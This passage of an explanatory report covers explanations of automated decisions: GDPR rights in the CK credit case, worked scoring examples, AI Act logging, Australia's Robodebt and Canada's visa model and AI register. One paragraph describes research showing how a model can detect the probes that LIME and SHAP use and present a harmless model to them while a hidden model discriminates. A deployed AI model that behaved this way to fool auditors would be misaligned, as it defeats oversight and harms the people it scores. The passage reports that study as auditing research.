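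Richard de la Tour expected few real conflicts, because companies don't have to disclose algorithms that a customer couldn't understand anyway. He is probably right about ordinary requests, but an expert checking an explanation needs the details a company is most likely to call secret, so the compromise depends on a public body examining them properly. In CK's case, the City Council of Vienna had accepted an explanation that a court had already found inadequate.

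### Three true explanations of one refusal

Even an honest company has to choose what to explain. Suppose a credit agency gives applicants points for four facts, including how reliably people in their district pay their bills, which is rated from 0 to 10. A phone company accepts anyone who scores at least 55.

| Input | Points | Applicant's value | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2 for every €100 | €1,800 | 36 |
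| Time at current address | 3 for every year | 2 years | 6 |
| Late payments in the past two years | −12 for each | 1 | −12 |
| District rating | 4 for every rating point | 4 | 16 |
| Total | | | 46 |

She is nine points short of the score the phone company requires. The agency could give her either of two true counterfactual explanations. She would have scored 58, and the phone company would have accepted her, if she had not made the late payment or if she had the same record but lived in a district rated 7.

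A feature attribution needs something to compare her with. Suppose the average applicant earns €2,400, has lived at the same address for seven years, has 0.5 late payments and lives in a district rated 5. That gives an average score of 83, which is 37 points more than hers. For a simple sum like this one, the agency can divide the difference among the four inputs:

contribution = points per unit × (her value − average value)

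Her income accounts for −12 points, her time at the address for −15, the late payment for −6 and the district for −4. These add up to −37. According to this explanation, which is also true, the main reason for her low score is that she moved recently.

She would probably complain about something different in each case. If the agency mentions the late payment, she might find that the bill belonged to a previous tenant and ask for a correction. If it mentions the district, she might object to being judged by her neighbours' debts, or suspect indirect discrimination if many migrants live there. If it mentions her recent move, she might argue that people who move for work are no less likely to pay.

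The agency can therefore influence the complaint without saying anything false. It might prefer to mention the late payment, because most people would consider that a fair reason to refuse credit. It could also give a different counterfactual, since three more years at her address or another €450 a month would have brought her to exactly 55.

Requiring the agency to report the smallest change would not determine which change to report, because one late payment, three rating points, three years and €450 have no common unit. Somebody would still have to decide how to compare them. A more useful rule might require the agency to report a change that the applicant could realistically make. But if she can't move house or earn more, the agency could then leave out counterfactuals about her address and income, which may reveal her best ground for a complaint.

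The judgment limits this freedom somewhat. The applicant must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used, so a letter that mentioned only the late payment would probably not be enough. The letter would also have to mention her address, but the ruling doesn't clearly require it to include how many points she lost because of her address.

Because the model has only four inputs, the agency could send the whole table with a few sentences of explanation. The court objected to merely communicating a complex formula, and this formula is simple. A complete table for a model with 315 inputs, like Rotterdam's, would be useless to most people, so someone would have to decide what to leave out.

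### Attributions that disagree or mislead

The attribution can change even if the score stays the same. Suppose the applicant is 26 and the agency compares her with a typical applicant under 30, who earns €1,900, has lived at the same address for two years, has no late payments and lives in a district rated 6. That person scores 68. The 22-point difference now consists of −2 for income, 0 for time at the address, −12 for the late payment and −8 for the district. Her recent move was the most important factor in the first comparison but has no effect in this one. Both calculations are correct, so an attribution is hard to interpret unless the agency also says whom it compared her with.

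Interactions between inputs also make it hard to say how much each one contributed to a score. Suppose a model deducts 20 points only when an applicant has a late payment and also lives in a low-rated district. If we start with an applicant to whom neither applies and add the late payment first, the score doesn't change until we add the district, so the district seems responsible. In the opposite order, the late payment seems responsible. One solution is to average each input's effect over every possible order, which gives each input 10 of the 20 points. These averages are called Shapley values, and a popular method called SHAP is based on them.

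Another popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a person's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. It need not always match SHAP, because the two methods answer slightly different questions. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared several leading methods and found that they often disagreed, and that data scientists commonly dealt with the disagreements by ad hoc rules of thumb. A company could therefore try several methods and pick the least embarrassing result.

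A dishonest company could go further and design a model to make these methods give misleading explanations. LIME and some versions of SHAP test the model on altered records, many of which look unlike any real person's. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built systems that detect such records and handle them with a harmless model, while a second model decides real cases by race or gender. The explanations often made the whole system look harmless. These demonstrations don't show that credit agencies do this, but an inspector shouldn't rely on an attribution alone when a company has a motive to hide something. Running the system on real people's records would be a better test, because the biased model would have to handle those.

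### How a recipient could check an explanation

An applicant who receives the inputs, the points and the threshold can check the inputs against her own papers and repeat the sum. But a matching total doesn't prove that the agency used that formula. Suppose the agency wants to hide its use of districts and claims to give 3 points for every €100 of income, 2 for every year at the address, −12 for each late payment and nothing for the district. Her score would still be 54 + 4 − 12 = 46.

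A second person's record could expose this. For a man with an income of €2,000, five years at the same address, no late payments and a district rating of 8, the real formula gives 87 points and the false one gives 70. If the agency's records show 87, the explanation it gave her must be wrong.

The Vienna expert proposed a check like this, in which D&B would have to list other scores produced by the same calculation rule in the six months before and after CK's. According to Richard de la Tour, the expert wanted full, unanonymised details of at least 25 comparable people. This would be a strong test of a simple formula, but CK would see other customers' financial information. Richard de la Tour thought anonymised examples could instead help her understand the decision. Under the court's ruling, an authority or court can also examine the real records and decide what she may see.

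It would be better if the authority chose the comparison cases itself, because a company that picks its own 25 examples could leave out the people for whom its explanation fails. The authority could also run CK's data through the same version of the system, alter one fact and see whether the score changes as the company claimed. The GDPR already lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work. A web page where the applicant could try such changes herself would be most convenient for her, but the judgment doesn't require companies to provide one.

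### Which decisions the data-protection right covers

The court's ruling applies to automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, meaning decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect a person legally or in a similarly significant way. As Richard de la Tour recounts, the Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by saying that the credit agency only calculates the score and the phone company decides.

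In the housing benefit example, the claimant has a good argument that the decision was automated in the GDPR's sense if officers normally follow the score. If they read each file carefully and often disagree with the model, she probably can't use this right, even if the score influenced the officer in her case. She would then have to rely on the officer's duty to give reasons. This may give an office an incentive to exaggerate how much its staff contribute to the decision.

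Article 22 forbids such automated decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the GDPR guarantees the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision. Governments would usually rely on a law to justify their decisions, and that law must itself include suitable safeguards. National legislation can also restrict access to information if this is necessary and proportionate. How much a benefit claimant can achieve with an explanation may therefore depend on her country's laws as well as on the GDPR.

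Within these limits, the right could help people who have no use for source code. Spain's data protection agency classified BOSCO's output as an automated decision, so a widow denied the electricity discount by BOSCO could ask which of her data it had used and what would have changed the result.

### What the AI Act requires of logs

The GDPR entitles people to information about a decision, while the EU's AI Act regulates the records that AI systems keep. The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. These include many systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are also high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments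 made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera to a database. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it checked, which inputs produced a match and who verified the results. There is no such list for credit scores or benefit models, so the log in the housing benefit example, which left the score unexplained, might well satisfy Article 12.

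Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Court of Justice's judgment. If an organisation deletes its logs after six months, a court may have no way to find out what the system did. The organisation need not keep every log for years, but it should preserve the relevant one as soon as someone disputes a decision.

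A competent authority can demand the logs from the provider by making a reasoned request, and deployers must cooperate with such authorities. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those dealing with discrimination, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. If the documents aren't enough, these bodies can ask the regulator to organise tests of the system. The authorities must protect trade secrets, including source code. None of these provisions gives the affected person the log, although she can use Article 15 of the GDPR to request her own personal data from it.

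The technical standards that should fill in the details were still unfinished in June 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, while its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage. ISO's undated catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, lists the international standard as "under publication". The standard covers common capabilities and requirements for logging, and a model of the information to record. The European standards matter more legally, because a company that follows a harmonised standard will be presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act.

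### Article 86 and its uncertain starting date

Article 86 of the AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right does not cover systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply.

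Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. It may therefore help where the GDPR right does not, such as when an officer reads a claimant's file carefully but bases her decision partly on the score. The article also concerns the whole decision, and the "main elements" the deployer must explain could include the legal and factual grounds as well as the system's output. If courts read the phrase this way, the claimant would get something closer to a justification. The article doesn't say how detailed the explanation must be, or require counterfactuals or attributions.

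Article 86 is narrower in other respects. It covers only AI systems on the high-risk list, and the Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs. A program like BOSCO, which follows rules written by people, may fall outside this definition. The GDPR has no such limit. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A customer in CK's position would therefore still rely mainly on the GDPR.

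It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the logging and human oversight duties for systems on the high-risk list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. As SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was not expressly postponed, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026.

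But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Arguably this doesn't matter, because Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list already exists. Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems in use before the new date only if the systems' designs change significantly from that date. This rule would cover every high-risk system in use today. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

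On this reading, a claimant might have to wait until August 2030 to rely on Article 86 against a benefit office that already uses a fraud model and doesn't change it significantly. A court might let claimants rely on the article sooner, since the legislators could have postponed it explicitly and did not. Even then, the office might not have the logs it needs to give a good explanation, because the duty to keep them starts later.

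### Explanations for one person at a time

The GDPR and Article 86 give the right to an explanation to the affected person, so a journalist whom the system has never assessed can't use either right to find out how it works. A refused applicant can publish the explanation she receives, but it concerns her own case and may leave out weights that matter more to others.

Suppose 500 refused applicants request explanations and give them to a newspaper. If 300 of the explanations mention late payments, this may reflect how the agency scores people, or only which reason it prefers to give. The newspaper would also have no information about the applicants the phone company accepted, so it couldn't compare error rates between groups, as the journalists did with Amsterdam's figures. It might still find contradictions, such as two people with the same data receiving different scores.

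Such findings could at least give an authority a reason to investigate. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the market surveillance authority, even if the system has never made a decision about them. The authority must take complaints into account, but it doesn't have to show the complainant what it finds, and the Act's confidentiality rules may prevent it from publishing the details.

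## Robodebt: a simple rule, known errors and years without correction

A reviewing body's finding helps only the person who complained if nobody publishes it and the agency carries on as before. This happened for years in Australia, where members of a tribunal ruled in private that the government was calculating welfare debts unlawfully. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, was trying to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, began as a pilot in 2015 and relied on a method called income averaging until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded in 2023 that the method had not produced accurate results or complied with the Social Security Act.

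### A year's income divided by 26

A person's benefit depended on her income in each fortnight, but the department took a yearly figure from tax records. Robodebt divided this figure by 26 and compared the result with the income she had reported while on benefit. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as undeclared income.

Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year, claims benefit for those 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in all. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also that recipients can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit and lose 50 cents for each dollar above that (both figures are invented).

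overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × (26,000 ÷ 26 − 150) = A$425

Over 13 fortnights on benefit, this adds up to a debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

Two other people might also have earned A$26,000 in the year and reported no income during their 13 fortnights on benefit. If the full benefit is at least A$925 a fortnight, the three compare as follows:

| Earned per fortnight on benefit | Earned per fortnight off benefit | True overpayment | Overpayment according to averaging |
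|---|---|---|---|
| A$0 | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| A$2,000 | A$0 | A$12,025 | A$5,525 |

The yearly figure is the same for all three, so nobody can tell from it who owes money. It may still justify asking questions, and the department had long used such mismatches to choose files for officials to examine, but Robodebt removed the examination. Carney (2026) reports in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the department had previously calculated about 20,000 debts a year by hand, while the automated scheme produced 20,000 a week. Terry Carney, an emeritus law professor, had ruled against Robodebt debts as a tribunal member, so he is not a detached observer, but courts and the Royal Commission later agreed with him about the law.

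Anyone with a calculator could follow this method. A complete log would have recorded the yearly income, the average and the debt. Rerunning the calculation would have produced A$5,525 again, because the system worked as its designers intended.

A faithful explanation would have been simple: the department divided a recipient's yearly income by 26. But that would not have justified the calculation, because the law set entitlements fortnight by fortnight. In a court document published by Victoria Legal Aid, one recipient argued that the financial year was an "irrelevant and arbitrary period", and that her income over that year showed only that there was "some chance" she had been entitled to less than she received.

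### Secrecy, payslips and legal advice

Recipients could not easily find out even this much because, as Carney notes, the government kept the scheme's workings secret. If the woman in the example received a demand for A$5,525 without the calculation behind it, she would have seen a figure that matched nothing she had earned or reported, and might well have assumed that she had filled in a form wrongly.

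Anyone who suspected a mistake had to disprove the debt. This normally meant finding old payslips. Because the scheme went back to 2010–11, some could be six years old and from employers that no longer existed. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) quotes Acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn, who wrote that the department had shifted "complex fact finding and data entry functions" to the individual. If people didn't respond, the department could send debt collectors or take their tax refunds.

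Someone who claims that another person owes money ordinarily has to prove it. Robodebt reversed this burden of proof, much as the presumption that computers work correctly had done for the subpostmasters. The department had less excuse than a party who knows nothing about the other side's affairs, because, as Carney points out, the government's own data contradicted its assumption that recipients had continuous and stable incomes.

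The government also had legal advice that recipients knew nothing about. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the government received advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would not be legal. In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz gave similar draft advice to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. Holmes found that the department should at least have sought the opinion of the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, immediately. Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it. A recipient could have used either document in an appeal, while the source code would only have confirmed that the system divided by 26.

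### Rulings that were neither published nor appealed

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could reconsider both the facts and the law behind a debt. In March 2017, Carney ruled there that averaging was unlawful, and he did so four more times that year. He held that recipients did not have to provide payslips to avoid being charged with a debt (The New Daily, *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt*, 2023).

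The Royal Commission found 431 cases, the earliest from 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances. Holmes found that these 114 decisions hadn't considered the legal provisions that might make averaging unlawful, so they are weak evidence that the law was uncertain.

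Almost nobody outside the cases heard about them, because the tribunal's first tier held private hearings and did not publish its decisions. An appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public, but the department accepted the rulings, cancelled or recalculated those people's debts, and went on averaging other people's incomes. Accepting a ruling affected only one debt, and it avoided the risk of a public loss that could have ended the whole scheme. An official warned in an email that failing to appeal a decision that reduced a debt to zero would "open up Pandora's box". The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning", although the official's fear would be reasonable in an agency that expected to apply a ruling to everyone in the same position.

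Carney puts the share of debts that reached the tribunal at one in 2,000. The 545 decisions the Royal Commission counted would make it roughly one in 1,500. On either figure, more than 99.9% of the debts never had an independent review. Recipients had to go through two internal reviews before going to the tribunal. The law also required a formal "decision" first, which officials refused or delayed making, leaving people to keep arguing with the department or give up.

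Ms Bundy, who managed the department's appeals branch, told the Royal Commission that she had not read the key ruling. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the branch had no way to pick out the few hundred that mattered. Its records didn't mark which debts came from Robodebt. To count the cases for the Royal Commission, staff had to search files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings, which suggested that somebody had entered an average. One extra field in the log would have made that search unnecessary and let managers see how often the tribunal was ruling against them.

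In September 2017, Carney learned that the tribunal would not renew his position after almost 40 years. Holmes found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Losing the position left him free to speak, and in 2018 he published his argument in a law journal. His article and another tribunal decision prompted the Department of Social Services to ask Clayton Utz for advice. His five unpublished rulings had not had that effect. The firm produced only a draft, which the department ignored.

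### An Ombudsman's report on usability

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation shows that publication alone would not have been enough. The Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, began investigating the scheme in January 2017. His office's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) says the online system had usability and transparency problems, many of which could have been reduced by better planning and testing. The Register's *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt recovery system* (2017) adds that the department knew averaging was risky and used it anyway.

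But the report also said the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt", according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). This was correct in a narrow sense, because the system could have calculated that the woman in the example owed nothing if she had entered zero for each fortnight on benefit. It was harder to say whether the department could lawfully demand A$5,525 if she did not enter those zeros. Carney argues that the Ombudsman failed to scrutinise the scheme's legality, and a department wanting to defend the scheme could quote the favourable sentence.

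The department agreed to all eight of the Ombudsman's recommendations. In an April 2019 follow-up, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" in carrying them out. By then the Department of Social Services had held the Clayton Utz draft for about eight months. Clearer letters and a better website would have helped people supply their payslips, but couldn't give the department a legal right to demand them. Because the Ombudsman measured progress against the original recommendations, the follow-up could report improvement while the main fault remained.

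### The Amato case

A court could have settled the legal question in public, but the department avoided a ruling in an earlier test case by recalculating the woman's debt from her actual income, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). The department could easily end a single case by giving that person the correct calculation, which it had not given everyone else. Craig Storen, a former general manager at the department, told the Royal Commission that officials had still considered averaging valid. Holmes asked him why, if they were so confident, they had not defended it in court.

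On 27 November 2019, the Federal Court found in *Amato* that the debt was unlawful. The decision to raise it was "irrational" in the legal sense, because the department had no evidence capable of proving the debt. Earlier that month, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, eight months after it received further legal advice.

In Carney's account, only the courts ended the scheme, and only because it broke the law. He asks what would happen if a future scheme had all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. The calculation could be just as wrong for the woman in the example, but a judge who reviews only lawfulness might have no ground to stop it. Parliament can make averaging lawful without making it accurate. *Rewinding Robodebt* (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 2020) reports that a 2020 law on income reporting already allowed averaging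 where officials cannot determine the period in which someone earned the money, though this exception is much narrower than Robodebt.

Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. Some sources give lower figures because they count only people who had already paid. The New Daily, for instance, reports that the scheme wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. It also reports that several people took their own lives while the department was pursuing them.

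A class action for compensation first settled in 2020. A second settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in additional compensation. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. Carney puts the total at A$2.4 billion. The write-offs and the second settlement add up to A$2.3 billion, so his figure presumably includes compensation from the first settlement.

### What the Royal Commission found out and recommended

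The Royal Commission could demand information that recipients and journalists had been unable to get. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and questioned 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Even so, direct evidence of what had happened was scarce, and Holmes had to reconstruct much of it from emails and briefings. The difficult part was establishing what officials and ministers had known, which no record of the system's calculations would have shown.

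The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It said the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation. It also said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear route to a review, that departments should say on their websites where they use automation and explain in plain language how it works, and that independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The Commission recommended that the government also consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit such systems for technical quality, fairness and usability.

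Publishing the rule in 2015 could have helped, because lawyers could have objected before the department sent hundreds of thousands of letters. Publishing it later would probably have achieved less. Carney writes that by March 2018 every interested Australian knew that a crude form of automation was behind the debts, though the details were still secret.

Other recommendations deal more directly with the warnings that officials ignored. Departments should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. They should also tell senior officials about important tribunal rulings, and the tribunal should publish first-tier decisions that matter for social security law or policy. The law should require agencies to assist the Ombudsman, who should keep a log of communications with them. That log would record how officials acted during an investigation, which a log of debt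 calculations can't do.

In November 2023, the Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. The two main recommendations on automation were only that it "consider" acting, so accepting them did not commit it to act. The government rejected the final, unnumbered recommendation, which was to repeal the automatic exemption of cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests. Outsiders could therefore still be unable to obtain the details of another such scheme if they were in cabinet papers.

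### The tribunal's new powers

The government replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, whose leaders can refer a recurring fault to ministers, department heads or the revived Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. The agency concerned must report within three months on what it has done, but this does not guarantee that it will fix the fault.

The first referral, in December 2024, concerned another dispute over how the department assigned earnings to fortnights. The department had already suspended recovery of the affected debts after an adverse ruling, a much faster response than in Robodebt. The council declined to hold an inquiry.

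In a separate case, the tribunal missed that, from April 2022, an automated system for penalising jobseekers who broke the conditions of their benefit did not match the legislation. The responsible department eventually noticed the mismatch and paused parts of the system. Carney considers the new powers a real improvement but insufficient, because a tribunal can report a pattern only if enough of the affected people appeal.

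### Automated decisions in late 2026

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. Public consultation on a framework ended in January 2025, and in July 2026 the government asked the Attorney-General to lead its development, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. By 5 November there was no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require privacy policies to disclose certain automated decisions, but Carney expects these disclosures to show that a system is in use but not how it works. The information commissioner reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four said publicly that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

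A similar problem appeared in care for older people. In November 2025 the government made an assessment tool mandatory that turns data collected by human assessors into a level of funding. Some people whose health had got worse received a lower level than before. As with Robodebt, the people who could see the error, in this case the assessors, at first had no power to overrule the result. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review by the time of a Senate inquiry in 2026. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the government has since agreed to allow corrections, but only to results that are "clearly incorrect".

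Parliament has also extended automation. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Parliament passed changes to the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disability support. In July, iTnews reported that the bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including those that involve discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that it would make automated decisions harder to review. Robodebt's averaging was a fixed rule that a tribunal member could compare with the statute, but a computer's discretionary decision may have no single correct figure to check it against.

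On 7 September 2026, Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill that would set binding rules for automated decision-making across the federal government. It would require risk assessments, notice to the people affected and meaningful explanations, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Officials would have to be able to override high-risk systems, and agencies could automate discretionary judgments only in specified circumstances. The bill would also create a public register and let the Ombudsman audit systems. In early November it was still before the House of Representatives.

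The bill's ban on unlawful automation would have added little in Robodebt's case, because averaging was already unlawful. The duty to explain might have helped more, because the woman in the example would have seen the mistake immediately in a letter that showed the division by 26. The audits would help only if the Ombudsman used them to ask whether the agency's calculation had a legal basis, which his office failed to do in 2017.

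## Canada's visa triage and public AI register: who can use what is published

The public register in Chaney's bill would resemble one that Canada already has. In November 2025, the Canadian government released a list of 409 AI systems that federal bodies were using, testing or developing. It has also published an assessment of a model that sorts visitor visa applications, together with an outside review. Anyone can read these documents, but they contain little that explains why a particular applicant was refused.

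### How Canada sorts visa applications

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses the model for visitors who apply from abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes it from the two published documents. The model sorts applications into tiers by complexity and automatically finds some routine applicants eligible. An officer still checks whether these applicants are admissible, which depends on matters such as criminal records, and can reconsider their eligibility if she finds something that affects it. Officers decide all other applications, and only officers can refuse an application.

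IRCC doesn't show officers the rules the model applied or the results of its analysis, so that the model won't influence them directly. But if the easy applications arrive with eligibility already settled, officers might still infer that the model did not classify the rest as easy.

The model is a single decision tree, which a person can read far more easily than the 500 trees in Rotterdam's model. Canada's National Research Council reviewed it and recommended experimenting with more complex models such as neural networks, but IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The reviewers also endorsed retraining the model every three months, so a copy from March may differ from the version that sorted an application in July.

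Refusals were a small minority of the cases used to build the model. If, for example, 90 of every 100 past applicants were approved, a model that approved everybody would be right 90% of the time but useless for finding the difficult cases. The developers therefore under-sampled the approvals, leaving many of them out so that refusals made up more of the training data.

Since 2018, IRCC has used a separate tool called Chinook, which is based on Microsoft Excel and condenses complex files into simplified views so that officers can decide faster. IRCC says Chinook is not AI and does not make decisions. Immigration lawyers have complained that officers sometimes relied on the condensed information instead of reading the whole application, and that refusals contained standard wording unrelated to the applicant's evidence.

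### How a model that cannot refuse can affect refusals

IRCC's assessment rates the visa model's impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the model automates only favourable findings. But favourable findings can still affect who gets refused. Suppose 1,000 equally eligible people apply. The model approves the eligibility of 500, and officers assess the other 500 and wrongly refuse one in ten. Those 50 people would have avoided these mistakes if the model had approved their eligibility. If the people it approves come mostly from countries whose citizens IRCC has often approved before, nationality affects an applicant's chance of being refused, even though the model refuses nobody.

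IRCC could reply that without the model, officers would have assessed all 1,000 applicants and wrongly refused 100. The model has halved the mistakes, and officers may have more time for the remaining applications. This is a good reason to keep the model, but IRCC should still be able to justify treating equally eligible people differently. The published documents don't let outsiders check whether it can. They give little detail about which facts determine the tier, and the assessment mentions bias testing for gender but includes little about nationality or wealth.

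### What the Federal Court reviews

When a refused applicant goes to court, the judge reviews the officer's decision. In *Ocran* (2022), a case about a study permit, the government filed an official's sworn statement describing how Chinook works. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that Chinook had made the decision, but the Federal Court found that an officer had. The judge accepted that software had helped assemble the material, but held that he had to decide whether the refusal was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI.

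This approach can help an applicant whose refusal ignores her evidence, because she can win without proving anything about the software. It helps less if she suspects that the summary left out an important document and the officer never opened the full file. IRCC has said that it keeps officers' final notes in its main case system but does not keep the Chinook spreadsheets. The final notes may therefore be the only record of what the officer considered.

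The notes can't be expected to show how the model sorted the application either, because the officer doesn't receive the model's analysis. In its assessment, IRCC mentions audit trails and a log of cases in which staff overrode the system, but it repeatedly states that such materials are not public. An applicant's lawyer would have to persuade a judge that these records mattered to the decision, even though IRCC says the officer made it without seeing them.

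### What departments must publish

The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for Canada's federal government, introduced the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) adds that departments must publish information about automated systems used in decisions that affect individuals.

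The assessment is a questionnaire that scores a department's answers and assigns an impact level from I to IV, which determines the safeguards the department needs. The visa model is at level II, for moderate and reversible effects. This level requires a peer review, quarterly reviews, basic bias testing, a way for people to override the system and a way for applicants to seek redress.

The visa assessment has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. Only nine of the 65 ask for a long explanation. A reader can learn that IRCC has a process for testing bias but not what the tests found, so she has to trust the department on the point she is most likely to want to check.

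### What applicants discuss on Reddit

Das and colleagues also studied how applicants try to understand the visa process. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, the oldest from June 2021. They used software to sort the posts into 42 groups by topic, then closely read the three groups that directly concerned visitor visas, which contained about 5% of the posts.

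One forum user described a friend who needed a transit visa for a stop of about four hours in Canada on the way to Japan. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for his time there, but the refusal letter called his finances "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". The user asked, "Is this not enough?" In similar discussions, people advised applicants to show that they owned property, include a letter from their employer and avoid any hint that they might want to immigrate.

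Others compared waiting times. One user reported that the official estimate had risen from around 210 days to more than 390, while another had received an answer after 270 days. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and worried that a second refusal would damage their chances later. Das and colleagues argue that IRCC's assessment overlooks the harm of waiting, and that the model's transparency helps auditors but not applicants.

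The posts support the second point better than the first. They show that people waited, but not that the model caused the wait, which it may have shortened for many. Around 160 posts by people who chose to write on Reddit also can't show what applicants in general understand. But the transit case illustrates why publishing the model would not be enough. An officer refused the traveller, so even the complete decision tree would not have told him how much money he needed. A sentence explaining why C$1,500 was too little for a four-hour airport transit would have been more useful to him.

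Das and colleagues warn that applicants who have to guess the criteria may present their circumstances strategically, or misrepresent them, to match what they think officers want. Officers then have more to verify, which can delay later applicants. Applicants with unusual circumstances are also less likely to get useful advice from forums, because fewer people there share their situation.

### The register's 409 entries

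A partly overlapping team examined the federal register in *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026). They tallied the characteristics of all 409 systems and classified what the descriptions disclosed about data, staff, rules and uncertainty. One researcher did the first round of classification, and the team settled disagreements by discussion without calculating how often they agreed. Their judgments about what the register emphasizes and omits are therefore less certain than their counts.

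An entry typically gives the system's name, purpose, users, developer, status, data sources, and reported or expected results. The register covers 42 organisations, although the federal government has more than 200. About 44% of the systems were still in development and 39% were in use. About 21% used personal information, but another 24% of entries did not specify their data practices. Microsoft was the most common outside supplier, with 46 systems.

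Around 86% of the systems are for government employees, but they can still affect the public, because an employee may use one to decide whom to search or whose application to examine. The Canada Border Services Agency's SSAName3, for example, searches and ranks records to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review its matches. A traveller whose name resembles a suspect's can't tell from the entry whether a match leads to an automatic search or only to a second look at her passport.

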